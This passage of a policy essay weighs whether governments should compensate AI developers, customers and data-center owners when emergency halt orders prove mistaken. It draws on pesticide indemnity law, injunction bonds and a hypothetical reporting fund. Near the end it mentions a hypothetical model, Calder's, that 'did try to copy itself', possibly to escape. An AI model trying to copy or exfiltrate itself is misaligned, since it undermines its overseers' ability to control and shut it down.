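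Congress made a more general promise to owners of pesticides in 1972. If the EPA suspended and then cancelled a pesticide, anyone holding stocks could recover up to what they had cost. In the 1980s, claims over two chemicals came to more than $30 million, and a third, dinoseb, was expected to cost up to $40 million (Ferguson and Gray, 1989, *1988 FIFRA Amendments*). The EPA's whole pesticide program had an annual budget of about $60 million. Other government funds eventually covered most of the claims, but the agency also had to dispose of the banned stocks. Representative Mike Synar complained that this was taking money away from work on suspending other unsafe pesticides. He also asked why taxpayers should reimburse companies for products that were an imminent hazard, when no other industry got such help.

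In 1988 Congress kept automatic payment only for end users such as farmers, according to the EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988). The money now comes from the Judgment Fund, a Treasury account for claims against the government. Manufacturers get nothing unless Congress votes money specifically for them. Sellers must give refunds unless they told customers in writing, at the time of sale, that they would not.

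Even the original scheme would not have helped a company whose product was safe. Under *7 USC 136m*, the EPA pays only if cancellation follows the suspension, so a manufacturer that wins its case and resumes sales cannot claim for the season it lost. Payment also cannot exceed the market value of the stock, which leaves out future profits. The scheme excludes anyone who knew facts showing that the pesticide was unfit for registration and kept producing it without promptly telling the EPA, a rule that would suit AI well.

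The Agriculture Department's payments for avian flu also reward early reporting. The department pays farmers for birds it orders destroyed but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who waits to report an outbreak gets less.

### What the AI proposals offer

The FRONTIER Act's emergency section and the AI Kill Switch Act contain no compensation clause. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 model act would compensate innocent parties, but its announcement does not define them. Marlow's customers would presumably qualify, as would the owner of a data center that an order left idle. Marlow itself might qualify if a competitor had forged the logs. The hard case is a developer that followed every rule and still built a dangerous model, because the developer did nothing wrong, but the halt was not a mistake.

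When one private company seeks a court order against another, the judge normally makes the company seeking it post a bond to cover the other's losses if the order proves wrong. Rule 65 exempts the federal government from posting one. The Supreme Court has said that without a bond, a party harmed by a mistaken injunction generally cannot recover damages. If Congress required a judge to confirm halt orders, it could drop the exemption for them and have the judge set at the start the most the government could owe. Commerce would then have to estimate the cost of an order before asking for it.

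Customers have even weaker claims than developers do. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a company that lost a valuable contract when the government requisitioned its supplier's entire output of steel. A customer could sue the developer for breach of contract, but most of these contracts limit the developer's liability, and many excuse failures that a government order causes. Business customers could ask for the arrangement that pesticide buyers have, which is a refund unless the seller has warned them they won't get one.

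### What payment does to officials and developers

An official who never has to pay may halt too readily, because the developer bears the loss while the official avoids blame for a disaster. The majority in the Chilean fruit case worried instead that if the government owed damages for every loss, the safest course for a commissioner would be to wait for more conclusive data while people might be eating poisoned fruit. The dissenting judges replied that liability for careless testing would mainly encourage careful testing.

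In the pesticide program, ending compensation did not produce a rush of emergency orders. Some members of Congress hoped in 1988 that ending indemnity payments would free the EPA to act more aggressively. But the agency had suspended dinoseb in 1986, when it still owed indemnities, and it then issued no emergency suspension until 2024. This evidence is limited because other things changed too, including a court defeat over dinoseb.

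Which part of the government pays probably matters as much as whether the government pays at all. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that officials respond much more to political consequences than to money leaving the Treasury. If the Judgment Fund paid for mistaken halts, Commerce might hardly notice. If the money came from the department's testing budget, one large award could leave it unable to examine the next model. Requiring Commerce to report each payment to Congress would make officials take notice without cutting the department's staff.

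Compensation can make developers careless. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full payment will build too much on land the government may soon take. An AI developer with the same guarantee might start a training run even if its own tests suggested officials would stop it. It would also have less reason to resolve officials' suspicions quickly.

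### A fund for developers who report

Suppose Marlow's staff find a worrying test result, and Marlow must decide whether to tell the government. In this invented example, a halt would cost Marlow $100 million. If Marlow reports the result, there is a 30% chance of a halt. If it hides the result, there is a 10% chance that officials find out, halt the model and fine Marlow $50 million. Reporting costs Marlow $30 million on average and hiding costs $15 million, so a company that cared only about money would hide the result.

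Now add a fund that pays 80% of the loss if the developer reported the problem and the halt proves mistaken.

| Outcome of a halt | Marlow reported the problem | Marlow hid the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model was harmless | Loses $20 million | Loses $150 million |
| The model was dangerous | Loses $100 million | Loses $150 million |

If three-quarters of the halts that follow reports are mistaken, the fund reduces the average cost of reporting by $18 million, to $12 million, which makes reporting cheaper than hiding. The fund would have to cover at least two-thirds of the loss to achieve this. A fine of more than $200 million would also make reporting cheaper without a fund, but only for developers that had run the test. A developer that avoided testing would have nothing to hide, so the fund should also require applicants to have completed a standard set of tests.

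A fund financed by a levy on developers could pay for all this. If ten developers each reported one problem a year, the fund would pay out about $180 million annually, or $18 million per developer. Each would owe the levy whether or not it reported anything, so the levy would not discourage reporting. Payouts would need a cap, because covering 80% of an $8 billion halt would cost $6.4 billion. For the largest companies, most of the incentive to report would therefore have to come from fines and from officials' willingness to start with narrow restrictions.

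The hardest question is what counts as a mistake. Even when a halt is justified, the model will usually be one that would never have caused a disaster, so paying for every such halt would quickly empty the fund. Under a workable rule, the fund would pay when the facts in the order prove wrong, for example if engineers find that Marlow 3's instructions do not work on real grid equipment. Somebody outside Commerce would have to make that finding. Calder might never qualify, because its model did try to copy itself and nobody may ever know whether it would have escaped. In such cases, the fund could cover the rent on idle chips after a set date, perhaps the 30th day, if officials still had no answer and the company had given them everything they asked for.
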